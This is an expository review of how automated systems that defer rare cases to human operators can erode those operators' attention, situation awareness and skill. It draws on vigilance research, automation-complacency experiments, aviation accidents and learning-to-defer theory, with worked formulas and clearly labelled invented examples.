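# How rare handovers from a model wear down the operator's vigilance and skill

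## Deferral, coverage and what the waiting operator can lose

Deferral divides decisions between an automated system and a person. The system decides the cases it can handle and passes the rest to an operator, such as a radiologist, content moderator, airport screener or pilot. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes online platforms moderating content this way, with an algorithm filtering out the posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and a team of moderators screening the others. Chemical plants and airliners used a similar division long before machine learning.

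The better the system, the fewer cases reach the operator. An operator who seldom decides anything may stop watching closely, may not know what the system has been doing, and gets little practice at the work that still requires a person. Some of the accuracy gained from the model can then be lost on the cases it hands over. How much is lost, and how fast, depends on how the system defers and on whether the operator's attention, awareness or skill has declined.

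### How a model defers

The simplest method is a confidence threshold. The model computes an uncertainty score for each case and abstains if the score is above the threshold. Researchers call this selective prediction, and *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) traces it to a 1970 paper by Chow.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines coverage, the share of cases the model decides itself, as φ = P(g(x) = 1), where g(x) is 1 when the model answers case x and 0 when it abstains. Selective risk is the expected loss on the answered cases, R = E[ℓ(f(x), y) | g(x) = 1]. If the loss counts mistakes, selective risk is the model's error rate on those cases. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and normally lowers selective risk too.

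A model can abstain without anyone being assigned to decide instead. In *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules from mass spectra, a rejected prediction remains available as a low-confidence candidate that an expert can take up. Once a person routinely receives the rejected cases, abstention becomes deferral, and the deferral rate is one minus coverage. At 90% coverage, the example used in *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026), the operator receives about 10% of the cases.

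A threshold takes no account of how good the operator is. Learning to defer does. Mozannar and Sontag train two functions together, a classifier that predicts and a rejector that chooses between the classifier and the expert. Their loss counts the classifier's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the expert's mistakes on the cases it hands over. The rule that minimises this loss is short:

defer case x when P(expert is right | x) ≥ max over y of P(y | x).

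The model hands a case over when the person's chance of being right is at least as high as the probability the model gives its most likely answer. Suppose the model gives its most likely reading of a scan a probability of 70%. If radiologists are right on 85% of scans like this one, the model hands the scan to a radiologist. If they are right on only 60%, the model keeps it, even though its confidence is the same. A fixed threshold of 80% would have sent the scan to a radiologist in both cases. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) treats the older fixed-threshold method as a special case of this rule, in which a fixed number replaces the expert's known accuracy.

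### The operator as a constant

Take a model that receives 10,000 cases a month and has a coverage of 90%. (The figures are invented.) It decides 9,000 cases and gets 97% of them right, which makes 8,730 correct decisions and 270 wrong ones. The operator receives the other 1,000 and gets 80% right. The team is therefore right 9,530 times, an accuracy of 95.3%. As a formula,

team accuracy = c × a + (1 − c) × h,

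where c is coverage, a is the model's accuracy on the cases it keeps and h is the operator's accuracy on the deferred ones. Had the model guessed on those 1,000 cases as well, and got 60% of them right, accuracy would have been 93.3%. Deferral is worth two percentage points.

This calculation treats h as constant, whether the operator sees a thousand cases a month or three. If h falls from 80% to 70%, half of the gain from deferral disappears, and at 60% none remains. The fraction lost does not depend on coverage. At 99% coverage the operator's total contribution is smaller, but the same ten-point fall still halves it.

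Much of the literature explicitly treats the operator as constant. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) describes the human as "a fixed predictor". Bondi and colleagues observe that most earlier work assumed people behave the same inside a human-AI team as outside it. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) build a deferral rule for an expert whose accuracy changes, and they say the standard framework assumes a constant expert. *Who Should Predict?* allows for a limit on how often the model may defer, because people are busy, and Bondi and colleagues maximise accuracy subject to a maximum deferral rate. Neither formulation sets a minimum deferral rate, since an operator assumed to be constant would need no practice.

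Medical evaluations have made the same simplification because they reuse old readings. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a system that decides the mammograms it is sure about and refers the others to a radiologist. On 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams from two German screening sites, the model alone did worse than the average radiologist. The combination did better than the radiologist, by 2.6 percentage points in sensitivity (the share of cancers found) and 1.0 point in specificity (the share of healthy women cleared), while the model took 63% of the exams off the worklist. But the radiologists' decisions in the combination were ones they had recorded in ordinary practice, without AI. Leibig and colleagues acknowledge that this spared them from modelling human–AI interaction. *Can we reduce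 the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification* used a similar shortcut, estimating the radiologists' new performance by altering their original scores for the exams that the model would have excluded. Such studies can show that a well-practised radiologist and a model complement each other, but not how that radiologist would read after two years on the reduced worklist.

Two experiments indicate that h does change. Bondi and colleagues showed 198 people camera-trap photographs from the Serengeti, all of which a model had deferred, and asked whether an animal was present. Participants were right 58.4% of the time when told nothing about the model and 61.9% of the time when told that it had deferred. The researchers suspect that people concentrated harder when they expected a difficult image. Pesenti and colleagues had 226 people sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth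 and non-smooth. Participants whose set was 90% smooth classified 62% of the smooth galaxies correctly, compared with 72% for participants with an even mix. The researchers tentatively suggest that a long run of identical answers made people doubt their own judgement.

Neither experiment varied how often the operator was needed, and both were single sessions. In principle, they refute the assumption of a constant, but they don't show how months of disuse would change the value.

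### Attention, the current picture and skill

An operator who waits can lose attention, awareness of the current situation, and skill, each on a different time scale. Attention fades within minutes on a quiet watch. If the system has been handling things by itself, the operator lacks a current picture of the situation at the moment of handover, which human-factors researchers call being out of the loop. Skill decays over months or years. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026), which models the effect of tools on human ability, describes skill decay with the curve −A(1 − e^(−mt)), so performance falls fastest soon after practice stops and then levels off at a loss of A. The paper fits this curve to the trend in a meta-analysis of 189 data points from 53 studies, and it also cites evidence that airline pilots' manual flying depends on recent practice.

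An operator can lose alertness, awareness of the situation or skill while keeping the other two. A pilot who flew by hand yesterday may still lose track of the flight's situation after six hours of cruise. A radiologist back from a year's leave can be wide awake, with the whole image on the screen, and still be out of practice. Loss of awareness is hardly a problem with a single X-ray, because most of what the reader needs is in the file. It matters more in an aircraft or a chemical plant, where the situation has a history and keeps changing while the operator tries to catch up.

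Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described all three in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper about process plants. Most later work on the subject starts from her argument. She argues that a designer who thinks the operator unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are watching the automatic system and taking over from it.

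She first considers what happens when the operator takes over. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with few actions and the output settles smoothly, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skill deteriorates without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to act and when, so a formerly experienced operator who has only been monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Takeovers usually happen when something is already wrong with the process, so an operator whose skill has declined needs more of it than usual.

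Knowledge also fades without use. People retrieve quickly what they use often, and operators develop an understanding of a plant only by applying what they know and seeing whether it worked. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

Operators need time to build a picture of what the process is currently doing. Manual operators, she notes, might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who must take over an automated plant at once has not had that time and acts on minimal information.

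Bainbridge cites the psychologist Mackworth's vigilance studies for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Plants therefore need alarms to detect problems, but someone still has to notice when an alarm fails, and operators do not closely watch a system that has worked acceptably for a long time. Even an alert operator cannot check the computer's decisions as they happen, because the computer was installed to decide faster, and on more variables, than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

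Where alarms are frequent, operators get practice in their daily work. The most successful automated systems rarely need an operator to step in, so they may need the greatest investment in training, which she calls perhaps the final irony.

Bainbridge's paper presents a reasoned argument with citations but no experiment of her own. The claim that unused skill fades is well supported, but the claim that monitoring is "humanly impossible" goes further than a decline in detection can establish, since detection can decline without reaching zero. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) revisited the argument three decades later in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, using case studies from three domains to identify where the ironies persist.

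### Announced handovers and silent errors

Machine-learning researchers define deferral as a handover in which the model signals that it will not decide, so the operator does not have to detect the need to take over. If the operator notices the signal and has time to respond, attention matters less than skill and, in a running process, an understanding of its current state.

A silent error is a case the model decides wrongly without deferring. Only an operator who is watching the model's decisions could catch it, so attention matters first. The operator also needs enough skill to know what a correct decision would have been. In a running process, the operator needs a current picture of the process as well.

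Silent errors are easy to overlook. Their share of all cases is coverage times selective risk. In the invented example, that makes 270 a month, more than the 200 mistakes the operator makes on deferred cases, and handling deferred cases better would not prevent any of the 270. Screening data give an idea of how silent errors grow with coverage. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* calculated what would have happened to 99,489 exams from the Norwegian screening programme if a model alone had cleared the low-scoring ones. Clearing 55.4% of the exams would have meant missing 15 of the 688 cancers that screening had found, and clearing 70.8% would have meant missing 21.

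Whether the operator's vigilance affects such errors depends on the workflow. In that Norwegian scenario, cleared exams leave the worklist without a radiologist seeing them, so no radiologist can catch the errors, however vigilant. A pilot or safety driver, by contrast, monitors the system continuously and is expected to notice errors. Loss of attention is mainly a problem in this second kind of workflow, and evidence about it transfers poorly to the first.

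Designers can make a system alert the operator and hand over in some cases where it would otherwise make an error silently. Bainbridge advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously". She had in mind controllers that keep compensating for a fault, which hides the trend until it is beyond control. Such a controller eventually hands over, but late, and to an operator who has seen nothing unusual.

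### The easy cases go first

Deferred cases are usually harder than average, because the model defers when it is uncertain. In the Serengeti data of Bondi and colleagues, the model was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and would have been right on 57.7% of those it deferred. People find many of the same images hard. Individual volunteers on the original project were right about 96% of the time over all images, while participants in the experiment were right on around 60% of deferred ones. This gap is not a clean measure of difficulty, because the two groups were different people and the researchers had chosen the experiment's sample so that the model was wrong on half of it. A comparison within the experiment gives stronger evidence. When participants could not see the model's prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the images the model had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had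 got wrong, which is about what guessing would give.

So h must be the operator's accuracy on deferred cases. Using the volunteers' overall accuracy of 96% in the invented example would give a team accuracy of 96.9% instead of the correct 95.3%.

The operator also stops seeing easy cases, which had been useful. In *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) consider the effects of letting software report normal chest X-rays by itself, which British regulations currently forbid. In studies they cite, tools set to miss less than 1% of abnormal images had a specificity of 28% to 67%, so they would remove between about a quarter and two thirds of the normal images from radiologists' lists. Nash and colleagues expect the remaining work to be more tiring. They also worry about calibration, because regularly seeing normal images keeps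 radiologists confident in calling an image normal, and without them the threshold for calling something abnormal may shift. Trainees would lose the images from which they learn what normal looks like, which some consider harder than spotting disease. These are informed opinions, and the article reports no measurement of such a shift.

There is also a credible argument for the opposite effect. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* argues that radiologists may read better after a model has cleared the easy exams, because they have fewer to read, cancers make up a larger share of what is left, and they know that a model has already sorted the cases. Both views could be right, because fewer exams and a higher share of cancers help from the first day, while a drift in calibration would build up over months. The same radiologist could therefore improve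 at first and decline later, and a trial of a few weeks would detect only the improvement.

### Deferral rate and handovers per operator

A low deferral rate does not by itself mean an idle operator. The number of handovers each operator receives in a month is

n = N × (1 − c) / k,

where N is the number of cases a month and k the number of operators who share the deferred ones. Bondi and colleagues settled on a deferral rate of 1% for the Serengeti cameras. With roughly 109,000 images a month, that still leaves about 1,000 for human review, or at most three hours of work in place of 302. One reviewer would see more than thirty difficult images a day. Fifty volunteers would see twenty each in a month.

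Higher coverage and more staff can therefore each reduce the number of cases an operator handles. In the invented example, coverage is 90% and five operators share 1,000 deferred cases, or 200 each. Each operator would get only 20 if coverage rose to 99%, or if coverage stayed at 90% and the number of operators rose to fifty. Skill presumably depends on how many cases an operator handles and whether they include the rare kinds that matter most. Attention depends on the time between events during a watch.

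When handovers are few, a decline in the operator's accuracy is also hard to detect. As Mou and colleagues point out, a deployed system can measure that accuracy only on the cases it defers. With 20 handovers a month and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the monthly figure is about nine percentage points. A fall to 70%, enough to cancel half the benefit of deferral in the example, would take three months or more to distinguish from chance.

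## Experiments on watching automation that rarely fails

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, but they missed more blips on their screens the longer they had been on watch. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth, the psychologist whose half-hour limit Bainbridge cited, to study the problem. His experiments, published in 1948, brought the study of vigilance into the laboratory.

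Mackworth's participants watched a pointer move round a clock-like dial in regular steps and had to report the occasional double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies review of research relevant to tank crews, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour session and more slowly after that. In many later experiments this decline, which researchers call the vigilance decrement, was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

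*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces curves from three early laboratories where people saw about 30 signals an hour. In one, the share of signals people detected fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to slightly above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other.

Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call during the watch, or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A telephone call gives little rest, so exhaustion is unlikely to fully explain the decline.

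### Why detection falls

Some psychologists argue that sustaining attention is hard work and depletes a limited mental resource. Others argue that watching is so dull that people's minds wander. A third explanation is that people see the signals just as well as before but become less willing to report them.

Signal detection theory provides a way to test the third explanation. It assumes that the observer gets noisy evidence about each event and reports a signal when the evidence exceeds some criterion. Researchers measure the hit rate H (the share of signals reported) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of non-signals reported as signals). From these they calculate

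sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F) and criterion c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal curve. An observer who reports 84% of signals and 16% of non-signals has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. If the observer becomes stricter, H and F both fall and c rises, while d′ stays the same. If the observer becomes worse at telling signals from non-signals, d′ falls.

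The three explanations predict different effects of rare signals. If depletion is the cause, the damage should depend mainly on how many events a person has to inspect. Making signals rarer without changing the rate of events should therefore change little, at least in the simplest version of the theory. If minds wander out of boredom, rarer signals should do more damage. Hits and false alarms should both drop, because a person whose mind has wandered doesn't report anything.

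A change of criterion would also produce more misses, even in an observer who is wide awake. To make as few mistakes as possible, an observer should demand stronger evidence for rare events. For the observer with a d′ of 2, the best criterion detects 84% of signals if half of all events are signals. If only 6% are signals, the best criterion detects just 35%, and false alarms fall from 16% to under 1%. This calculation treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. The observer should keep detecting 84% only if a miss is about 16 times as bad as a false alarm, which it may well be in an aircraft or a chemical plant. Detection would decline during a watch because people at first expect too many signals and gradually learn how few there are.

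*The vigilance decrement* describes a 1969 experiment in which Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun tested the effect of rare signals. Participants saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report any row in which one disk was slightly larger. These rows, the signals, made up between 2% and 36% of the total. Participants had more hits and more false alarms when signals were common, and both tended to fall as the watch went on. Sensitivity did not change over time, but the criterion for reporting a signal became somewhat stricter, more so when signals were rare, as the third explanation predicts.

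*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that many studies also found a stricter criterion for reporting a signal without a loss of sensitivity. Sensitivity seems to decline mainly in very demanding tasks, where signals are faint, events come quickly or the observer has to rely on memory. People who first trained with frequent signals also did better later, whether signals were then frequent or rare, so expectations seem to persist. But the review also gives evidence for depletion, because detection gets worse when events come faster, even if the probability that an event is a signal stays the same.

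Mind wandering is difficult to separate from the other two explanations. Suppose that the observer with 84% hits and 16% false alarms stops paying attention for 30% of the watch and reports nothing during those lapses. The measured rates drop to 59% and 11%. By the formulas above, d′ falls from 2 to about 1.4 and c rises from 0 to 0.5. A researcher would conclude that the observer had become less sensitive and stricter, although neither was true while the observer was looking. *The vigilance decrement* makes the same point without the numbers, and this problem weakens much of the evidence for the other two explanations.

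A more recent experiment indicates that people can miss far more failures when failures are rare. Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich (2021), in *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, had people watch dots move along marked paths towards an object in the centre of a screen. Most dots turned away in time, and participants had to press a button when a dot of the relevant colour did not. In one condition 50% of the dots of that colour failed to turn, and in the other 6% did. In the first block of just under two minutes, participants missed 29% of the targets when they were frequent and 40% when they were rare. With frequent targets, misses then fell to about 17% and stayed there. With rare targets, they rose throughout the half hour, to as much as 76% in the last block.

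That last figure is imprecise because each block in the rare condition contained only two targets, but results in the two conditions already differed by the fourth block. Both conditions had the same number of dots, so a simple depletion theory doesn't easily explain why performance improved over time in one and declined in the other. Boredom and a change of criterion are both consistent with the results.

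### Automation with a constant error rate

Operators who supervise automation often have other work to do, unlike people in a classic vigilance experiment, who only watch. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied this situation in two experiments with a flight simulation on a personal computer. Forty people took part in four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

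These errors were silent, since the routine gave no sign that it had missed anything. The researchers defined the routine's reliability as the percentage of malfunctions it detected. This percentage stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than those whose automation changed in reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues called this automation-induced complacency and presented it as the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability changed.

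The most likely reason is competition for attention. Tracking goes visibly wrong as soon as a person neglects it, while neglecting the automated task usually has no consequence, so a person with three tasks gains something by leaving that one to the computer. If the automation's reliability is constant, nothing prompts the person to reconsider, whereas a routine that suddenly misses more malfunctions draws attention back to itself. A person with only one task has nothing else to attend to. This explanation fits the results, but it is inferred from them. An explanation based on boredom fits less well, because it would have predicted trouble in the single task too.

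"Complacency" suggests that the operator is at fault, which the experiment cannot establish. Checking the automated routine takes time away from the tracking and fuel tasks. Someone who seldom checks it may be dividing attention sensibly among the three tasks and will still miss some failures. To decide whether the person checked too little, a researcher would need to know how serious each kind of mistake was. A missed malfunction is still a problem for whoever is responsible for the aircraft, even if the operator divided attention sensibly.

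Constant reliability is also normal for a deployed model, at least between updates and while incoming cases stay similar. The constant condition included a low level of reliability, so a less accurate model would not necessarily keep its operator more watchful.

### One failure in half an hour

The automation failed repeatedly in the 1993 experiments, so participants had some opportunity to learn that it needed checking. An operator of a very good system may work for a long time before the first failure. In *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made the automation fail exactly once in a 30-minute session and varied when the failure happened.

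One experiment compared three groups. One did tracking, fuel management and engine monitoring together. Another only monitored the engines, on the same complex display. A third did a simple visual vigilance task similar to the classic ones. In the groups doing all three tasks or the simple vigilance task, more people caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who only monitored the engines did equally well early and late.

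None of the explanations fits all three results well. Competition for attention can explain the decline among people with three tasks and its absence among those who only monitored the engines, but not the decline in the simple task, where nothing else competed for attention. Boredom could explain that decline, and also the lack of one in engine monitoring alone, if the engine display was interesting enough to hold people's attention. *Vigilance and Target Detection* gives this idea some support. It describes experiments with 6 to 36 signal sources in which the decrement was small or absent for several hours. But an experiment with three displays produced a decrement from the first signal onward, so it would be unsafe to conclude that a richer display keeps operators alert.

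The single failure makes the experiment realistic but limits what it can measure. Each person either catches the failure or misses it, so the result is the share who caught it. That share does not show whether those who missed it were looking elsewhere or saw something odd and dismissed it.

Molloy and Parasuraman also found that people doing all three tasks were worse at noticing the automation's single failure than at noticing engine malfunctions when they controlled the engines themselves. So the extra work alone does not explain the poor monitoring. Being in control seems to help people notice malfunctions, which is the reason for deliberately handing tasks back to them.

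### Thoughts and eye movements during supervision

If reliable automation makes operators complacent, their thoughts might also drift more often. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, tested this at ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, on 16 volunteers who came from the laboratory. The participants supervised an autopilot that steered a drone around obstacles. It chose the wrong side in 40% of cases on one day and 7% on another. Each session lasted about 50 minutes. About every two minutes, participants answered a question on a second screen about where their attention had just been.

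Thoughts unrelated to the task rose from 30% of the answers in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. Another 33% of the answers in the last ten minutes were about something related to the task, such as the participant's own performance, but not the task itself. Participants were therefore thinking about what the drone was doing only about a fifth of the time in those last ten minutes. They trusted the more reliable autopilot more, rating their trust at 3.8 out of 5 compared with 2.9 for the other, but their thoughts drifted about equally often with both. With 16 participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but the result suggests that attention can drift whether or not the operator trusts the system.

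When participants' minds had wandered, they also rated the task as less demanding, their pupils were slightly smaller, and they blinked more. Both eye changes are consistent with taking in less of what is on the screen.

Yet participants caught most of the errors. On average they detected 4.6 of the five errors made by the reliable autopilot and 23.4 of the 27 made by the unreliable one. (The paper swaps the labels of the two conditions here, which must be a mistake because the reliable autopilot made only five errors.) Three of the reliable autopilot's five errors came in roughly the last ten minutes, when minds wandered most. Even if every miss happened then, participants caught about 87% of those three.

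Gouraud and colleagues did not design the experiment to test detection, and two features made detection easier. An orange circle appeared around an obstacle when the drone came too close. Participants also had to click twice for every obstacle, so they had something to do about every 45 seconds. The experiment therefore measured mind wandering under conditions where it was unlikely to harm performance.

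The main variable in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026) was how long participants waited before they had to respond. Twelve volunteers aged 24 to 31 watched an autopilot's altitude, speed, flap position and heading for about 90 minutes, with a short break. All four values fluctuated slightly. When one changed markedly, participants had to judge whether it had moved in the same direction as the previous marked change. The wait for each marked change ranged from 8 to 92 seconds, and short waits were the most common.

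People responded more slowly after longer waits. If both times are in seconds, the fitted slope implies that responses were about a quarter of a second slower after the longest wait than after the shortest. The length of the wait had no clear effect on accuracy, which averaged 90%. But participants gave no answer in about 10% of trials, and the researchers removed these trials from the analysis. The removed trials may include changes that participants overlooked, which are a central concern in vigilance research, so the stable accuracy is only partly reassuring.

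The eye movements suggest that a long wait and a long session have different effects. In the seconds before a change, people who had waited longer moved their eyes less and looked at each place for slightly longer. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer, and looked at each place more briefly. Ficarella and colleagues interpret the first pattern as disengagement from the task and the second as falling alertness, although responses did not become slower over the session.

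This distinction could matter for a device that warns of inattention, because an operator can disengage within a minute and a half while still alert. Such a device is some way off, since the researchers' best classifier used eye data to predict whether the next response would be fast or slow and was right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Applying the results to deferral

In all of these experiments, people had to notice something themselves, so the results apply to silent errors in workflows where someone watches the model's decisions. The slower responses after long waits might also occur when a handover is announced, but participants in that experiment had to find the change before they could judge it, and the delay may have come from finding it.

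The loss can still be large enough to affect the model's value. In the earlier invented example, the model makes 270 silent errors in 9,000 decisions a month. Suppose an operator watches every decision and catches 70% of the errors when fresh but 50% late in a watch, about the same fall as in two of the early laboratory curves. At the lower rate, 54 more errors get through each month, which lowers team accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, compared with the two points gained from deferral. With the gap that Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues found between frequent and rare targets at the end of their sessions, the loss would be 1.6 points. These figures leave out correct decisions that the operator might wrongly overturn.

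Operators of good models will encounter errors less often than most of these participants did. At an error rate of 3%, as in the example, an operator who checks one decision a minute would encounter an error about every 33 minutes, which makes errors about as rare as the single failure in Molloy and Parasuraman. At 0.1%, the operator would wait almost 17 hours on average. Extending the laboratory results that far is guesswork. The criterion explanation implies that detection would keep falling as errors become rarer, unless the operator gives enough weight to the consequences of a miss.

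Professionals might do better than volunteers because they know the work and the consequences of a mistake. They might also do worse because they may have spent thousands of hours with a system that worked. Gouraud and colleagues raise this difference when discussing their own novices. The wartime radar observers were trained and motivated, but their detection still declined within a single flight.

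## Taking over after long automation: experiments and Air France 447

An alarm or a takeover request spares the operator the watching that Mackworth's observers found so hard. The operator still has to work out what the system was doing and what has changed, choose an action and carry it out. If T is the time left before something goes seriously wrong, the handover succeeds only if

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) < T.

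An announcement shortens the first term, but long automation lengthens the second, because the operator has to find out most of what they would already know if they had been controlling the process.

Mica Endsley, an engineer who has studied this problem in aviation, calls the missing knowledge "situation awareness". Her 2000 presentation, *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, divides it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes being out of the loop as losing one or more of these levels.

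Endsley's main example is the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew wanted to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, marked R on their chart, and entered R into the flight computer. In the computer's database, R meant a different beacon near Bogotá, so the aircraft turned left, away from Cali. The experienced crew took over a minute to notice and several more to work out what had happened. They turned back towards Cali while the aircraft was still descending. They knew their altitude, but nothing indicates that they knew how close the terrain was until the ground-proximity warning sounded.

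The automation gave no alert for that handover. But once the pilots noticed the turn, they were in the same position as an operator who has just heard an alarm, and they took longer to understand it than they had to notice it.

Automation sometimes hides what the operator needs to know, as Bainbridge warned. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 over the Pacific with a gradually failing engine. The autopilot compensated, so the pilot did not know about the engine until the autopilot also failed. The aircraft then stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

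### Taking the automation away

Researchers can study the problem by letting people work with automation for a while and then switching it off. In a 1995 experiment, participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. Some made every decision themselves, some received advice from the program, and some left everything to it. When the expert system failed, slower decisions were associated with low situation awareness. Participants who had kept more control lost less awareness. The researchers thought the loss most likely came from the shift from working on a problem to receiving a solution.

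Kaber and Endsley divided control more finely, into four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They defined ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, by assigning each function to the person, the computer or both. In batch processing, for example, the person generates and selects the options and the computer carries them out. Under supervisory control, the computer generates, selects and implements the options, and the person helps only with monitoring.

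Thirty students tried to eliminate coloured boxes moving towards the centre of a screen, in four ten-minute trials. In two trials, the automation handed control back three times at random moments, for one minute each time. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation three times and asked the students what was happening and what would happen next, so that they could measure awareness directly without waiting for a mistake.

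While the automation worked, people dealt with the most boxes when the computer helped only with implementation. They dealt with fewer when it helped generate options. The most boxes reached the centre under fully manual control. After a failure, according to Endsley's presentation, people recovered most slowly at levels of automation where they had lined up tasks in advance. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which appears to analyse the same experiment, attributes the poorer recovery to removing the person from implementation. Help with implementation, the most useful kind in normal operation, could therefore make recovery harder when it stopped.

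Choosing the actions did not guarantee that operators knew the current situation, probably because a plan made in advance goes out of date. Someone who queues five actions and lets the computer carry them out has made every decision, but may not know which ones the computer has finished when control comes back.

These trials also help separate the effects of lost awareness from those of lost skill. Skill doesn't decay much in ten minutes, and the participants had only just learned the task, so something faster than skill decay must explain a slow recovery. For the same reason, we can't infer from the experiment how an operator would perform after six hours out of the loop or six months out of practice.

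### What eighteen experiments found together

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it took over a larger share of a function, or took over later functions such as choosing and carrying out an action. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

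The measure of agreement was Kendall's τ. If C is the number of pairs of conditions in which the more automated one ranks higher on performance, and D the number in which it ranks lower, then without ties

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

The value of τ ranges from −1, when every increase in automation went with a lower rank, to +1, when every increase went with a higher one.

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
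|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Perceived workload | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore improved routine performance but tended to harm performance after a failure. In an experiment without ties, a τ of −0.34 would mean that the more automated condition did worse after a failure in 67% of comparisons and better in 33%.

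The evidence for harm is weaker than the evidence for benefit. Of the nine experiments that measured manual performance after the automation failed, five found that it got worse with more automation, three found practically no relationship, and one found that it improved. The researchers used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the expected direction, and obtained p = 0.03 for performance after failure and just under 0.05 for situation awareness. Two-sided tests would double both values, putting them above the usual threshold of 0.05.

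Better situation awareness did not always come with faster recovery either, so an operator can answer questions about a display correctly and still be slow to resume control. In the 1999 analysis of the moving-box task, situation awareness was better at higher levels of automation (τ = +0.60), but recovery had almost no consistent relationship with the level (τ = +0.03). The levels that slowed recovery were apparently not simply the highest ones.

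The researchers reported a much stronger result for experiments that crossed the boundary between automation that analyses information and automation that selects an action, where the τ for performance after failure was −0.90. They suggest that choosing actions keeps people ready to take over, and recommend leaving the operator some part in both making and implementing decisions if a breakdown would be serious. This is plausible, but only two of the six experiments in that group seem to have measured manual performance after a failure, with τ values of −0.82 and −1.

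Since τ uses only ranks, none of these figures can be converted into seconds of delay or extra errors. The researchers also treated any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie, so they could have missed real effects in small experiments. Most participants were students, although the few experiments with experts showed no clear difference in the pattern. More fundamentally, Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss this meta-analysis in an exchange with Kaber, doubt that anyone can deduce from such experiments how people will perform in a complex plant, because simple and complex systems differ in kind.

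The difference between coverage and degree of automation matters for deferral. Models with 50% and 99% coverage both fully decide the cases they don't defer. The meta-analysis shows what can happen when a system stops in the middle of a task, but it does not measure the effect of making such stops rarer. In *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, Endsley addresses both quantities, arguing that operators become less likely to know critical information and to be able to take over as a system gains more automation and as that automation becomes more reliable. The 18 experiments support her claim about more automation. The monitoring experiments of Parasuraman and colleagues bear on her claim about reliability, but only for silent errors.

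### How quickly drivers take over

The largest body of research on announced handovers is about cars. SAE International, an engineering organization, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the car also monitors the road, so the driver is allowed to do something else but has to take over when asked.

In published experiments, drivers have taken a median of about 2.5 seconds to resume control in urgent situations, and in some cases up to 15. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 76 metres in 2.5 seconds and about 460 in 15. Slow responses matter more than the typical one because a fleet designed around the median would give many drivers too little time to take over.

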